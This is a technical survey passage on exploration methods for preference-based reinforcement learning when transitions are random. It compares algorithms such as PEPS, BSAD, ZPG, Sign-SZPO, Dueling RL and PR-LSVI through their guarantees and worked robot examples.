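No published experiment appears to test an XPO-style bonus with random transitions. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) compares its bonus with those of XPO, VPO and SELM, but only on single responses to chat and maths prompts. *Sign-SZPO* includes a grid experiment with random transitions, but its online DPO baseline has no exploration bonus.

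*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that DPO "fails catastrophically" on a grid where 10% of moves slip, and attributes this to DPO confusing good decisions with good luck. But DPO also learned from a random policy's trajectories, while the successful two-stage methods could use the known transition probabilities, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of luck.

The bonus may still work when transitions are random. Xie and colleagues derived it by averaging the trajectory identity over the reference policy's runs, and the luck term averages to zero under any policy, so the formula for the achievable value still holds. But the DPO loss is still wrong. In the risky corridor, XPO would quickly gather comparisons between left and right, and then, as its bonus shrank, settle on the same wrong policy as DPO.

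The missing experiment would test the DPO loss and REFUEL's least-squares loss, each with and without the bonus. It would use a simulated grid where the reference policy takes the best route less than once in a thousand attempts and the chance of slipping is 0%, 10% or 20%. The least-squares learners would get their scores from a reward model fitted to their own comparisons. All four learners would train on fresh trajectories and receive the same number of labels, so on-policy data could not explain a difference between them.

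Over many random seeds, the experimenters would record how soon each learner first takes the rare route and the true average reward of its final policy. If the bonus speeds up discovery at every slip rate but the final reward falls short only under the DPO loss, developers could keep the bonus and replace the loss. The bonus might also be too weak, because it pushes the learner away from familiar behaviour but does not specifically encourage it to repeat an uncertain move until it learns how likely each outcome is.

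A version for language models could use a simulated user who either always gives the most likely reply or draws replies at random. This would change how random the transitions are while keeping the model, prompts and rater the same.

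## Exploration without a reward model in random environments

A robot can choose an action at a junction by trying each one several times, having a rater compare the results and keeping the winner. It doesn't need a reward function or a formula like the one behind DPO. The method still works when transitions are random if the robot can reach every junction often enough and the action that wins comparisons also has the highest average reward.

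### When comparisons have no winner

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proved that this approach finds a near-optimal policy from a finite amount of data. It also showed how the approach can fail when the rater always prefers the run with the higher reward. Suppose one policy earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first policy has ten times the average reward but loses 90% of comparisons.

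Policies can even beat each other in a circle. Suppose the robot can deliver by three routes:

| Route | Reward | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Always 3 | 3.0 |
| Ramp | 4 with probability 0.6, otherwise 1 | 2.8 |
| Lift | 5 with probability 0.4, otherwise 2 | 3.2 |

The ramp beats the hall 60% of the time, the hall beats the lift 60% of the time, and the lift beats the ramp 64% of the time. None of them is a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option more than half the time.

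Xu and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. If one policy has a higher value than another from some state, they require a run of the better policy to win with probability at least 1/2 plus a fixed multiple of the difference in value. The best policy is then the Condorcet winner. The assumption holds if the rater's choice probabilities increase linearly with the difference in reward, or if transitions are deterministic and the rater picks the better run with a fixed probability above 1/2.

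But a Bradley-Terry rater can violate the assumption when transitions are random. In the safe and risky corridors, going left wins 53% of comparisons although its value is 0.8 lower. Xu and colleagues list Bradley-Terry among the models that satisfy their assumption, but with random transitions this is guaranteed only if the formula applies to the values of policies and not to the rewards of single runs.

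### Settling one state at a time

In a *dueling bandit* problem, the learner repeatedly picks two options from a fixed set, sees only which one wins, and must find the best. Xu and colleagues use algorithms that return, with high probability, an option that wins at least 1/2 − ε of the time against every other. Some of these algorithms require *strong stochastic transitivity*, which the three routes violate. Under this rule, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

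Preference-based Policy Search (PPS) treats each state as a dueling bandit problem with the actions as options. It starts with the last step and works backwards. At each earlier step, the robot tries an action and then follows the policy it has already learned for the later steps, so two runs differ only because of the action being tested and chance. PPS needs a simulator that can put the robot in any state.

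Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS) does without the simulator. For each state *s*, again starting from the last step, it does the following:

1. The robot receives an artificial reward of 1 for reaching *s* and 0 everywhere else. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm called EULER learns to collect it.
2. When the robot reaches *s*, it takes one of the two actions that the dueling bandit algorithm wants to compare and then follows its settled choices to the end. On its next visit to *s*, it takes the other action.
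3. The rater compares the two runs from *s* onward.
4. After enough comparisons, the robot fixes the winning action at *s*.

The artificial reward has nothing to do with the rater's wishes, so step 1 is reward-free exploration.

If total reward is at most 1, PEPS finds a policy within ε of the best using on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Mistakes can add up over the H steps, so the action chosen in each state must be accurate to about ε/H, which takes about A(H/ε)² comparisons per state. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the total is 4 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Any algorithm needs at least about SA/ε² comparisons, or 40,000 in this example.

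PPS has the same bound on comparisons, so working without a simulator requires no extra labels, but it does require many more steps in the environment, on the order of H³S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH³/ε. Another version of PEPS uses all its visits for comparisons instead of stopping at a preset accuracy. This replaces the first term with H²S²A/ε² but multiplies the number of comparisons by S/H, which is 10 in the example. Both versions share the second term, so with 100 states the reduction in steps matters only when ε is below about 0.01.

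In simulations, PEPS found better policies than two earlier methods, including the posterior sampling of Novoseller and colleagues, with the same number of episodes. The tests used a 4×4 grid with deterministic moves and randomly generated problems with 20 states and random transitions. On the random problems, PEPS led by more than two standard deviations. The budgets were only two to eight episodes per state, so PEPS can be useful long before its guarantee applies. However, the tests measured only the final policy, while both earlier methods aim for low regret during learning.

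### Comparing batches instead of single runs

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) kept the backward search but changed what the rater sees. In its example, a safe action always earns 1, while a risky one earns D with probability 1/D and slightly less than 1 otherwise. When D is large, the risky action earns nearly 2 on average, but it beats the safe action in only one of every D comparisons on average.

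They therefore show the rater M runs of each action and ask which batch is better on average. If the largest possible reward, D, is 10, a moderately sized batch of risky runs wins if it contains at least one big payoff, which is more likely than not once M is at least 7. In general, the best action becomes the Condorcet winner once M is on the order of D²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action in a state and any other.

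Their algorithm, Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD), repeats the following for each step of the problem, from the last to the first:

1. **Equalised visits.** On its way to the current step, the robot follows an exploration rule that favours actions it has rarely tried. It reaches each state in rough proportion to the highest probability with which any policy could reach it. The same exploration therefore serves every state at that step, whereas PEPS learns to reach them one by one.
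2. **Batched duels.** In each state, the algorithm picks an action that could still be the best and the challenger with the highest plausible win rate against it. After M runs with each, the rater compares the two batches.
3. **Adaptive stopping.** The algorithm moves back a step as soon as every state has an action that beats each alternative more than half the time, even after subtracting a margin of error.

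With probability at least about 1 − δ, BSAD finds the exact best policy within a number of episodes on the order of

$$\frac{H^3 S A^3 M \log(1/\delta)}{(\bar\Delta\, p)^2}$$

where logarithms of the other quantities are left out. Here Δ̄ is the smallest margin above 1/2 by which a best action wins its batched comparisons, and *p* is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the least accessible state. BSAD therefore finishes sooner when the choices are clear.

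But BSAD has to find the best action in every state. If no policy can reach some state more than once in a thousand runs, the factor 1/*p*² is at least a million, even if a mistake there would barely lower the expected reward. The bounds for PEPS have no such factor because PEPS only needs to find a policy within ε of the best one.

BSAD also needs less memory than PEPS. It stores on the order of SA² numbers, mainly win counts for each pair of actions in each state. PEPS also estimates the transitions, and Zhang and colleagues give its memory use as S²A². For 1,000 states and 4 actions, these formulas give 16,000 numbers for BSAD and 16 million for PEPS.

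The guarantee assumes that one deterministic policy is best from every state at every step. Such a policy always exists when rewards add up over the steps, but BSAD also allows a rater who scores a run as a whole. If the rater wants a robot to visit both wings of a building, the best turn at a junction depends on where the robot has already been, so the algorithm cannot find the best turn from the junction alone. Without this assumption, the number of samples could grow like A^H. The analysis also assumes that the rater never misjudges which batch has the higher average.

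### A two-step example

In the safe and risky corridors, going right earns 5, and going left earns 7 if the door is open (probability 0.6) and 0 if it is shut. We now add a second step in which the robot either stays silent or beeps, and a beep lowers the reward by 1. We set M = 10 and allow a 5% chance of any mistake, divided equally among the four decisions.

BSAD starts with the second step. Silence wins every batched comparison, so a confidence test (Hoeffding's inequality) can rule out beeping after 9 comparisons in each state. Then BSAD moves back to the junction, where the robot goes left or right and stays silent afterwards. The batch on the left has the higher average only if the door was open at least 8 times out of 10, so the batch on the right wins 83% of the time.

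| Decision | Win rate of the better action | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Open door: silent or beep | 100% | 9 |
| Shut door: silent or beep | 100% | 9 |
| Clear corridor: silent or beep | 100% | 9 |
| Junction: right or left | 83% | 20 |

There are 47 comparisons in total. Each uses 20 runs, so the robot must visit every second-step state 180 times. It needs about 450 trips to the left to find the door shut that often, which also gives it enough visits to the open door. Including 180 trips to the right and 400 runs for the junction, the robot makes about 1,030 runs in all. BSAD's confidence test is stricter, so the real figures would be higher.

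PEPS compares single runs. It would also choose silence, but at the junction this rater prefers the left run whenever the door was open, which is 60% of the time. PEPS would therefore send the robot left, as DPO does.

Batches correct this, but the rater must watch 940 runs to give 47 answers. Zhang and colleagues expect that batches are not much harder to judge than single runs if the batches are not too large. Two of them are less optimistic in *Sign-SZPO*, noting that people may not average a large batch accurately.

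Their experiment with BSAD used a small two-step problem based on the risky action above, with D = 10. Batches of 2 and 4 led to the wrong policy, as expected from the threshold of 7. With larger batches BSAD found the best policy, and the number of episodes it needed fell and then rose as the batches grew. BSAD did almost as well as Q-learning, a standard algorithm that is given the rewards. It did better than two methods that fit a reward function, including the reward-agnostic algorithm of Zhan and colleagues. But a problem this small hardly tests exploration, and Zhang and colleagues designed it to show why batches are necessary.

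### Perturbing the policy

PEPS and BSAD keep separate records for every state, which is impossible for a robot that sees the world through a camera. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, instead adjust the *d* parameters of a policy such as a neural network. Their algorithm, ZPG, repeats these steps:

1. It changes the current parameters θ by a small distance μ in a random direction *v*.
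2. It runs the original policy and the changed one N times each, which gives N pairs of trajectories.
3. It asks M raters about each pair and records the fraction *pₙ* who prefer the run from the changed policy.
4. It converts each fraction into a difference in reward, averages these differences, and moves the parameters in the direction

$$\hat g = \frac{d}{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sigma^{-1}(p_n)\right)v$$

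where σ⁻¹(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) undoes the logistic function. If the changed policy did better, the parameters move toward it, and otherwise they move away.

ZPG avoids DPO's error in the risky corridor because it converts the raters' preferences on each pair into a reward difference before averaging. Like a reward model that scores outcomes, it gets +2 from comparisons with an open door and −5 from those with a shut one, which average to the correct −0.8. ZPG needs many raters for each pair, since only about 7 in 1,000 would prefer the robot that got stuck.

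ZPG also requires the *link function*, which turns differences in reward into choice probabilities. Sign-SZPO, a later algorithm by Zhang and Ying, does not. It uses a majority vote to determine only whether the changed policy is better or worse, then moves the parameters a fixed amount toward or away from it.

The vote can favor the worse policy when outcomes are random. With Bradley-Terry raters and single runs, a policy that goes left slightly more often wins slightly more than half of its comparisons, so Sign-SZPO would gradually learn to go left. The algorithm therefore also allows comparisons between batches of runs. Its error bound includes a term for differences in value too small for the rater to detect reliably, and only larger batches can reduce this term.

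### Why perturbation does not reach distant states

Both algorithms provably approach a *stationary* policy, one that no small change in the parameters would noticeably improve. The best policy is stationary, but so is a mediocre one if every small change makes it worse or has no effect.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 only if it turns the right way at 20 junctions in a row, and any wrong turn leads to a dead end. A policy that turns at random succeeds about once in a million runs. If a perturbation happens to raise the chance of a correct turn from 50% to 51% at every junction, the robot succeeds about 1.4 times in a million. If ZPG runs each policy 1,000 times, the raters will almost certainly see only failures and have no reason to prefer either policy.

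The theorem still holds here because the starting policy is already almost stationary. If the policy has one parameter per junction (the log-odds of turning the right way), the gradient's length is about two millionths. PEPS would handle this problem much better because it uses artificial rewards to train the robot to reach each junction in turn, whether or not any delivery has succeeded. Its bound grows as a power of the number of junctions instead of exponentially.

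Zhang and Ying acknowledge that ZPG lacks "strategic exploration". They warn that it may miss trajectories that are hard to reach and may produce pairs too similar for raters to judge. By contrast, XPO uses an exploration bonus and is guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy, but only when transitions are deterministic.

ZPG's guarantee also requires a huge number of answers from raters. It takes on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ answers, ignoring logarithms, to bring the squared length of the gradient below ε, where d is the number of parameters. With 100 parameters, d⁸ is already 10¹⁶.

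### Tests with random and deterministic transitions

Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a 5×5 grid where each move goes in the opposite direction 40% of the time. They compared it with DPO, online DPO, and a fitted reward model combined with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the average return of the final policies. The Weibull raters follow a different link function, which was given to ZPG but not to the other methods.

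| Method | Bradley-Terry raters | Weibull raters |
|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 |
| Reward model and PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 |

Most of DPO's shortfall probably came from staying close to a poor reference policy rather than from its problem with luck. Online DPO uses the same kind of loss and came within 0.23 of ZPG when the raters followed Bradley-Terry. The main difference is that it replaces the fixed reference policy with the current one. ZPG's lead over the reward model in the first column is also small, given the reported margin of error of 0.09 for each figure.

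The robot started in the centre of the 25-cell grid and made 20 moves, so it could easily wander into most of the cells by chance. The test therefore provides little evidence about exploration. It also used a billion simulated judgments per method, from 1,000 raters on each of 1,000 pairs in each of 1,000 rounds. ZPG still did well with 100 raters per pair, but that is still 100 million judgments.

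The main experiments with Sign-SZPO used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that runs, and Hopper, one that hops on one leg. In each of 1,000 rounds, each method received one pair of trajectories judged by 101 simulated raters. The raters used either the logistic link function of Bradley-Terry or a linear one, but every method that needs a link function assumed the logistic one. The results are average returns over 50 random seeds.

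| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

ZPG lost between 250 and 390 points with the wrong link function, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50. This is good evidence that a majority vote protects against wrong assumptions about the rater. But Zhang and Ying describe the transitions in these environments as mainly deterministic, so the results don't show how well either method works when transitions are random. All the methods also started from a policy trained to imitate an expert, which removed much of the need to explore.

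A smaller test used a 5×5 grid with random disturbances. Sign-SZPO roughly matched the best of the other methods with Bradley-Terry raters and did well with linear ones, even though the raters compared single runs. Linear raters are an easy case, however, because their choice probabilities vary linearly with differences in reward, so the randomness of single runs averages out and the majority vote favors the better policy.

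### Preferences that keep changing

PEPS, BSAD and the perturbation methods all assume that the user's preferences stay the same. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) allows preferences to change arbitrarily between episodes and to form cycles. The learner shows the user a pair of options at every state it visits and learns which one the user prefers. The pair can also affect what happens next, as when a recommendation changes what a user looks for.

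Since there may be no Condorcet winner, they measure an option by its *Borda score*, the probability that it beats an opponent drawn at random from all the options. At least one option always has the highest score. Among the three routes, the lift scores highest with 51.3%. It also has the highest average reward, but in other cases the two winners can differ.

To estimate these scores, the learner shows a completely random pair with a small fixed probability at every state. Tsuchiya and colleagues proved that the best achievable regret grows like T^(2/3) over T episodes, compared with √T for many problems with numerical rewards. Ignoring other factors, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000 over a million episodes. Regret grows faster partly because each pair affects the next state, so a comparison that reveals the best option may also lead to a worse state for the rest of the episode. Not knowing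 the transition probabilities adds only terms that grow more slowly with T.

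## Exploration with a reward model in random environments

In the risky corridor, a reward model that scored outcomes gave the right answer from the same comparisons that led DPO to the wrong one. But that calculation assumed the robot already knew how often the door was open. A robot that doesn't know this has to repeat moves with uncertain outcomes until it learns their odds. It also has to produce pairs of runs whose comparison reveals what the rater wants.

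Optimistic algorithms handle both tasks and have strong guarantees, but the ones for random transitions all require a search that nobody knows how to do efficiently. Algorithms that draw their hypotheses at random can avoid this search, but their guarantees are weaker or require stricter assumptions.

### Keeping every policy that might be the best

Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the total reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of *d* known features, written φ(τ), with unknown weights *w*. The features can describe the trajectory as a whole, so the model can represent a rater's preference that the robot visit both wings of a building, which BSAD could not learn. The example of the safe and risky corridors needs only three features, which record whether the trajectory ended in a slow delivery, a quick delivery or a stuck robot. Their true weights are 5, 7 and 0.

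If the learner knows the transitions, it can compute the average features φ(π) of any policy. These are (1, 0, 0) for going right and (0, 0.6, 0.4) for going left, which gives the correct values of 5 and 4.2. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner fits weights ŵ to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
2. It updates a matrix V, which adds up the products (φ(π₁) − φ(π₂))(φ(π₁) − φ(π₂))ᵀ over all past pairs of policies. The matrix records how thoroughly those pairs have tested each combination of features.
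3. It keeps a policy π as a candidate if, for every other policy π′,

$$\big(\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\big)^{\!\top}\hat w+\gamma\,\big\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\big\|_{V^{-1}}\ge 0, \qquad \|x\|_{V^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^{\top}V^{-1}x}$$

4. It runs the two candidates whose average features differ most in this norm, and the rater compares the runs.

The norm is large for combinations of features that past pairs have rarely tested, and γ reflects the uncertainty in the fitted weights. Step 3 therefore keeps a policy as a candidate unless the learner estimates that some other policy is better by more than the margin. Suppose the learner estimates that going left is worse than going right by 0.8, with a margin of 2. Left remains a candidate, and the robot tries both corridors. Once the margin falls below 0.8, the learner rules out left and both runs go right.

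This keeps regret low because a candidate is worse than the best policy by at most roughly its margin. The learner always runs the pair with the largest margin, so the rounds that could add the most regret also reduce the uncertainty fastest.

If the transitions are unknown, the learner estimates them from its own trips. It also computes a bonus for each state and action it expects a policy to encounter, and this bonus shrinks with repeated visits. The learner adds these bonuses to the test in step 3 and to the choice in step 4, so the robot may take a route either because the rater's answer would be informative or because the robot has rarely gone that way.

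With known transitions, regret grows like d√T and does not depend on the number of states. With unknown transitions, S states and A actions, the bound is on the order of

$$\kappa\, d\sqrt{T}+H^{2}\sqrt{SAdT}+H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT}$$

ignoring logarithms. The factor κ measures how hard it is to infer differences in reward from choices. It is about 5 if total reward lies between 0 and 1, and about 150 if differences in reward can reach 5. With 10 features, 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and κ = 5, the first term is 50√T and the other two add up to about 26,000√T. Almost all of the bound comes from learning the transitions.

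Steps 3 and 4 are hard to carry out because, with these numbers, there are already about 10⁶⁰² deterministic policies, even if each may depend only on the current state and step. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, point out that the usual shortcut, dynamic programming, does not apply. It works backwards from the last step and picks the best action in each state, which is possible when a score adds up over the steps. The norm in step 4 doesn't, because how much a left turn contributes depends on what both policies do everywhere else.

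### Fitting the preferences themselves

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) dropped the assumption of linear rewards. Its algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), has no reward function. It fits a function that gives the probability that one trajectory is preferred to another, and keeps every function that fits the past comparisons nearly as well as the best one. The bonus for a pair of trajectories is the largest difference between the probabilities that any two of the remaining functions give for that pair.

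PbOP treats transitions similarly. Methods with numerical rewards usually judge a transition model by how well it predicts the value of the next state. PbOP has no such values, so it uses as its target the assignment of values to states for which the plausible transition models' predictions differ most. As in Dueling RL, it discards policies that are clearly worse than another policy. From the rest, it runs the pair with the largest total bonus.

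The regret bound grows like √T and depends on the eluder dimensions of the two sets of functions, not on the number of states. But PbOP measures regret in win probability instead of reward. It compares against a policy that wins at least half its comparisons with every other policy, and assumes that such a policy exists. In the risky corridor, that policy goes left, because left wins 53% of comparisons. PbOP would therefore learn to go left and count a regret of 0.031 for each run on the right, although going right earns 0.8 more reward on average.

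Dueling RL avoids this outcome by defining the preference between two policies as the logistic function of the difference in their average rewards, not by how often single runs win. Under this definition, left beats right with probability σ(−0.8) ≈ 0.31. Pacchiano and colleagues show that, with this definition, regret in reward and regret in preference agree up to constant factors when rewards are small.

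When everything is linear in known features, the bound for PbOP is within a factor of about √H of the best possible. The proof of the lower bound simulates a rater from pass-or-fail scores. If one run passed and the other failed, the simulated rater picks the one that passed. Otherwise it picks either run with equal probability. An algorithm that learned quickly from comparisons could therefore learn quickly from such scores too, but Chen, Zhong and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn from them faster than a certain rate.

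They also analyse a rater who compares every pair among *n* runs. For the same total number of runs, this divides the preference part of the regret bound by √*n* but leaves the transition part unchanged. With four runs per round, the rater makes six comparisons instead of the two they would make if the runs were split into separate pairs. This suits a robot whose trips cost more than the rater's time. PbOP remains impractical because it also searches over all policies, and its inventors describe it as computationally inefficient.

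### Choosing values and rewards together

The outcome-based algorithms of Chen, Jia and colleagues search over value functions instead of policies. Algorithm 1 is for a learner that receives one numerical reward *r* at the end of each episode. It uses a set of candidate value functions *f*, a set of candidate reward functions R, and the second set of value functions *g* that removes the variance caused by random transitions. It needs three quantities:

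$$\ell_{\mathrm{rew}}(R)=\sum_{(\tau,r)}\big(R(\tau)-r\big)^2$$

$$\mathcal{E}(g,f,R)=\sum_{\tau}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(y_h-g_h(s_h,a_h)\big)^2,\qquad y_h=\max_a f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a)+R_h(s_h,a_h)$$

$$\ell_{\mathrm{val}}(f,R)=\mathcal{E}(f,f,R)-\min_{g}\,\mathcal{E}(g,f,R)$$

The first measures how badly R predicts the total rewards. In the second, y_h is the value that *f* and R imply for step *h*, given the state that followed. The third measures how badly *f* satisfies the Bellman equation if R is the true reward, after subtracting the part of the error that comes from luck. Each round then has two steps:

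1. The learner picks the value function and the reward function together, by solving

$$(f^{(t)},R^{(t)})=\arg\max_{f,R}\Big\{\lambda\max_a f_1(s_1,a)-\ell_{\mathrm{val}}(f,R)-\ell_{\mathrm{rew}}(R)\Big\}$$

2. For each *h* from 1 to H, it follows the greedy policy of *f*⁽ᵗ⁾ for *h* steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest of the episode. It adds all H runs to its data.

The reference policy can be any fixed rule, such as always turning right, and there is no KL penalty. Switching to this policy at different points helps the learner work out which steps produced the total reward.

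Algorithm 3 extends this to comparisons. In step 2, the rater compares each of the H runs with a run that follows the reference policy from the start. In step 1, the Bradley-Terry loss replaces the squared error for rewards, and the learner subtracts the value of the reference policy:

$$(f^{(t)},R^{(t)})=\arg\max_{f,R}\Big\{\lambda\Big[\max_a f_1(s_1,a)-\hat V_R^{\mathrm{ref}}\Big]-\ell_{\mathrm{val}}(f,R)-\ell_{\mathrm{pref}}(R)\Big\}$$

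Here V̂ is the average of R over the reference policy's runs so far. As in XPO and VPO, this baseline prevents the learner from gaining anything by adding a constant to every reward.

Suppose the reference policy always goes right. A hypothesis in which the door is open 90% of the time can still gain an advantage, because going left would then be worth 6.3, which is 1.3 more than the reference policy earns. The robot therefore goes left. The door is really open 60% of the time and the average value of the next state is 4.2, so each trip adds about (6.3 − 4.2)² ≈ 4.4 to that hypothesis's value loss. After about 0.3λ trips, the true hypothesis scores higher and the robot goes right. Algorithm 3 thus makes the robot return to an uncertain door, which the XPO bonus does not specifically do.

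The proof splits the overestimate of a policy's value into the average Bellman error, measured with the fitted reward function, and the average error in the total reward. It can't use the true rewards to measure the Bellman error, because data on totals don't show how each total divides between the steps. For example, a reward function that gives 5 for entering the clear corridor and 0 for the delivery fits the data as well as one that gives 0 for entering the corridor and 5 for the delivery.

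Both algorithms need a number of episodes on the order of

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}H^3\log N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

to come within ε of the best policy, where N measures the size of the sets of functions and total reward is at most 1. In Algorithm 3, this is also the number of labels. The bound hides a constant that grows exponentially with how sharply the rater reacts to differences in reward. Coverability again counts states and actions at each step, so C_cov H³ is only 16,000 in the building with 20 junctions in a row.

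In return, the learner needs suitable sets of reward and comparison functions, and must solve a maximisation problem that contains a minimisation problem. Chen, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such problems are computationally inefficient to solve, though they are common in theory this general.

### How fitting the reward first can fail for ever

Chen, Jia and colleagues constructed a problem in which a learner never finds the best policy, however long it runs, if it takes the simpler approach of fitting a reward function first and then exploring optimistically as if that function were correct.

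Suppose every trip ends with a choice between handing the parcel over and leaving it at a desk. The robot receives a numerical total after each trip, and has two reward functions to choose from:

| | True reward | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| The trip itself | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Handing over | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Leaving at the desk | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Total if handed over | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Total if left at the desk | 0.39 | 0.39 |

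As long as the robot has only left parcels at the desk, both reward functions predict the total perfectly. If the fitted function is the wrong one, handing parcels over looks worse, so the robot keeps using the desk and never collects the observation that would reveal the mistake.

Optimism about values does not help, because the learner calculates Bellman errors with the wrong reward function. It keeps every value function with a small enough error and follows the one that predicts the highest value. The true value function predicts 0.40, and each delivery adds 0.08 to its squared error. Another candidate predicts 0.59 and sends the robot to the desk, and each delivery adds only 0.04 to its squared error. So whenever the learner keeps the true value function, it also keeps one that predicts a higher value and sends the robot to the desk.

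Algorithm 1 avoids this problem by choosing the reward function and value function jointly. The true pair fits all the data and predicts a value of 0.40. The wrong reward function, paired with its own best value function, also fits the data but predicts 0.39. Once errors have ruled out the candidates with higher predictions, the learner picks the true pair. The robot then hands over a parcel and receives 0.40, whereas the wrong reward function predicted 0.38.

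The robot loses only 0.01 per trip in this example, and the proof assumes that ties between reward functions always go against the learner. The transitions are deterministic, so chance does not cause the failure. The learner fails to explore, as in online DPO, where the data could not distinguish two hypotheses and the learner never collected data that could. Fitting the reward separately is safe if the choice of trajectories does not depend on the fit, as in the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues.

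### When the learner sees only the total

The bounds for Algorithms 1 and 3 are not much worse than those for a learner that receives a reward at every step. This no longer holds if the problem is easy for some reason other than small coverability. Chen, Jia and colleagues proved that for some two-step problems with *d* features, a learner with per-step rewards needs about d²/ε² episodes, while a learner that receives only the total reward for each episode needs exponentially many in *d*.

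The construction resembles a game of "hot and cold". The robot picks one of a great many shelves, each represented by a direction in *d*-dimensional space. Let *c* be the closeness of its choice to the right shelf, which is 1 for the right shelf and at most 2/3 for any other. The rewards are

$$R_1=\tfrac13\big(1+c+\max(0,\,c-\tfrac23)\big),\qquad R_2=\tfrac13(1-c)$$

A robot that sees R₂ can tell how close it is and work out the right direction from a moderate number of attempts. But *c* cancels in the total, which is 0.667 for every wrong shelf and 0.778 for the right one. A robot that sees only the total has to try the shelves one by one, and there can be about 1.5^(d/2) of them. With d = 200 features and ε = 0.1, that is 4 × 10¹⁷ shelves, compared with d²/ε² = 4 million episodes for the learner with per-step rewards.

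The theorem is about numerical totals, but comparisons do not help here either. If both runs choose a wrong shelf, their totals are equal and the rater picks between them at random. The theorem is also consistent with the earlier bounds. Coverability is at least the number of shelves, so the bound for Algorithm 3 is exponential too. Dueling RL rules out this problem by requiring the total reward to be linear in the features. Here each step's reward has a simple form, but the total lacks the property that makes the per-step reward easy to learn.

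### Drawing hypotheses at random

Dueling posterior sampling, by Novoseller and colleagues, chooses each policy with probability equal to the current posterior probability that the policy is the best. The method needs no confidence sets, and the robot can find the best policy for each posterior draw by ordinary dynamic programming.

Suppose the robot already knows the rewards 7, 5 and 0 but not how often the door is open, and starts out believing that every probability of its being open is equally likely. Going left is the better choice only if the door is open more than 5/7 of the time. After finding it open on 3 of 5 trips, the robot believes there is a 23% chance that this is true, so it goes left in the same share of its draws. After finding it open on 30 of 50 trips, the chance falls to about 4%. The robot keeps returning to the door as long as a return might still be worthwhile, and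 there is no bonus to tune.

The algorithm also samples the rewards, so it can explore the rater's preferences in the same way. When the rater prefers one trajectory to another, the algorithm must also infer which states and actions were responsible. Its guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning that regret per round approaches zero but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

### Noise that suits dynamic programming

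Wu and Sun gave the first algorithm for preference feedback proven to have both regret that grows like √T and a running time polynomial in the size of the problem. They assume a *linear MDP*, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in *d* known features of the state and action. This includes small problems with S states and A actions where each state-action pair has its own feature, so d = S × A.

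The algorithm, PR-LSVI, adds random noise where an optimistic method would add a bonus. Each round goes as follows:

1. The learner fits reward weights to the labelled pairs by maximum likelihood. It adds Gaussian noise that is large for combinations of features that these pairs have not tested.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it estimates the value of each action by least squares and adds noise that is large for rarely visited states and actions. Where it has almost no data, it ignores the estimate and assumes the highest value still possible.
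3. It runs the greedy policy for these noisy values, and also the greedy policy from the previous round.
4. It asks the rater to compare the two runs only if it is uncertain enough about the answer.

Adding noise to the reward weights avoids the problem that made Dueling RL intractable, which is that the uncertainty about a whole trajectory does not divide into a bonus for each step. The noisy weights still define a reward for each step, so dynamic programming can find the best policy for those rewards.

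Noise also gets the robot out of the parcel trap, even though PR-LSVI fits its reward function first. Suppose the reward has one feature for handing over a parcel and one for leaving it at the desk, and every labelled pair so far compares two parcels left at the desk. The noise in the difference between the two weights then has a standard deviation of 1.41 times the algorithm's noise level. This is far larger than a gap of 0.01, so about half the draws favour handing over, and the robot soon tries it. After 100 comparisons between the two options, the standard deviation falls to 0.10 times the noise level.

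The second run comes from the previous round's policy because two runs of the current policy would become more and more alike as it converged. The proof also requires the comparison policy to be independent of the current round's noise. Successive policies can still agree, but step 4 then avoids wasting a label.

To decide whether to ask for a label, the learner draws pairs of reward functions from its noisy distribution and checks how much they disagree about the difference in reward between the two runs. It asks only if the average disagreement exceeds a threshold. The disagreement is always zero for two identical runs, so this learner would never request the uninformative labels that online DPO collected in the corridor. The learner can estimate the disagreement from a moderate number of draws, whereas most earlier rules for reducing the number of labels required tracking every hypothesis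 still consistent with the data.

A higher threshold saves labels but increases regret. Over a million rounds, the guarantees scale as follows, leaving out all factors except the number of rounds:

| Threshold | Regret | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.03 | 32,000 | 1,000 |

With the highest threshold, the learner uses a thousandth of the labels and has about 32 times the regret. Wu and Sun cite an earlier lower bound showing that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off as the number of rounds grows.

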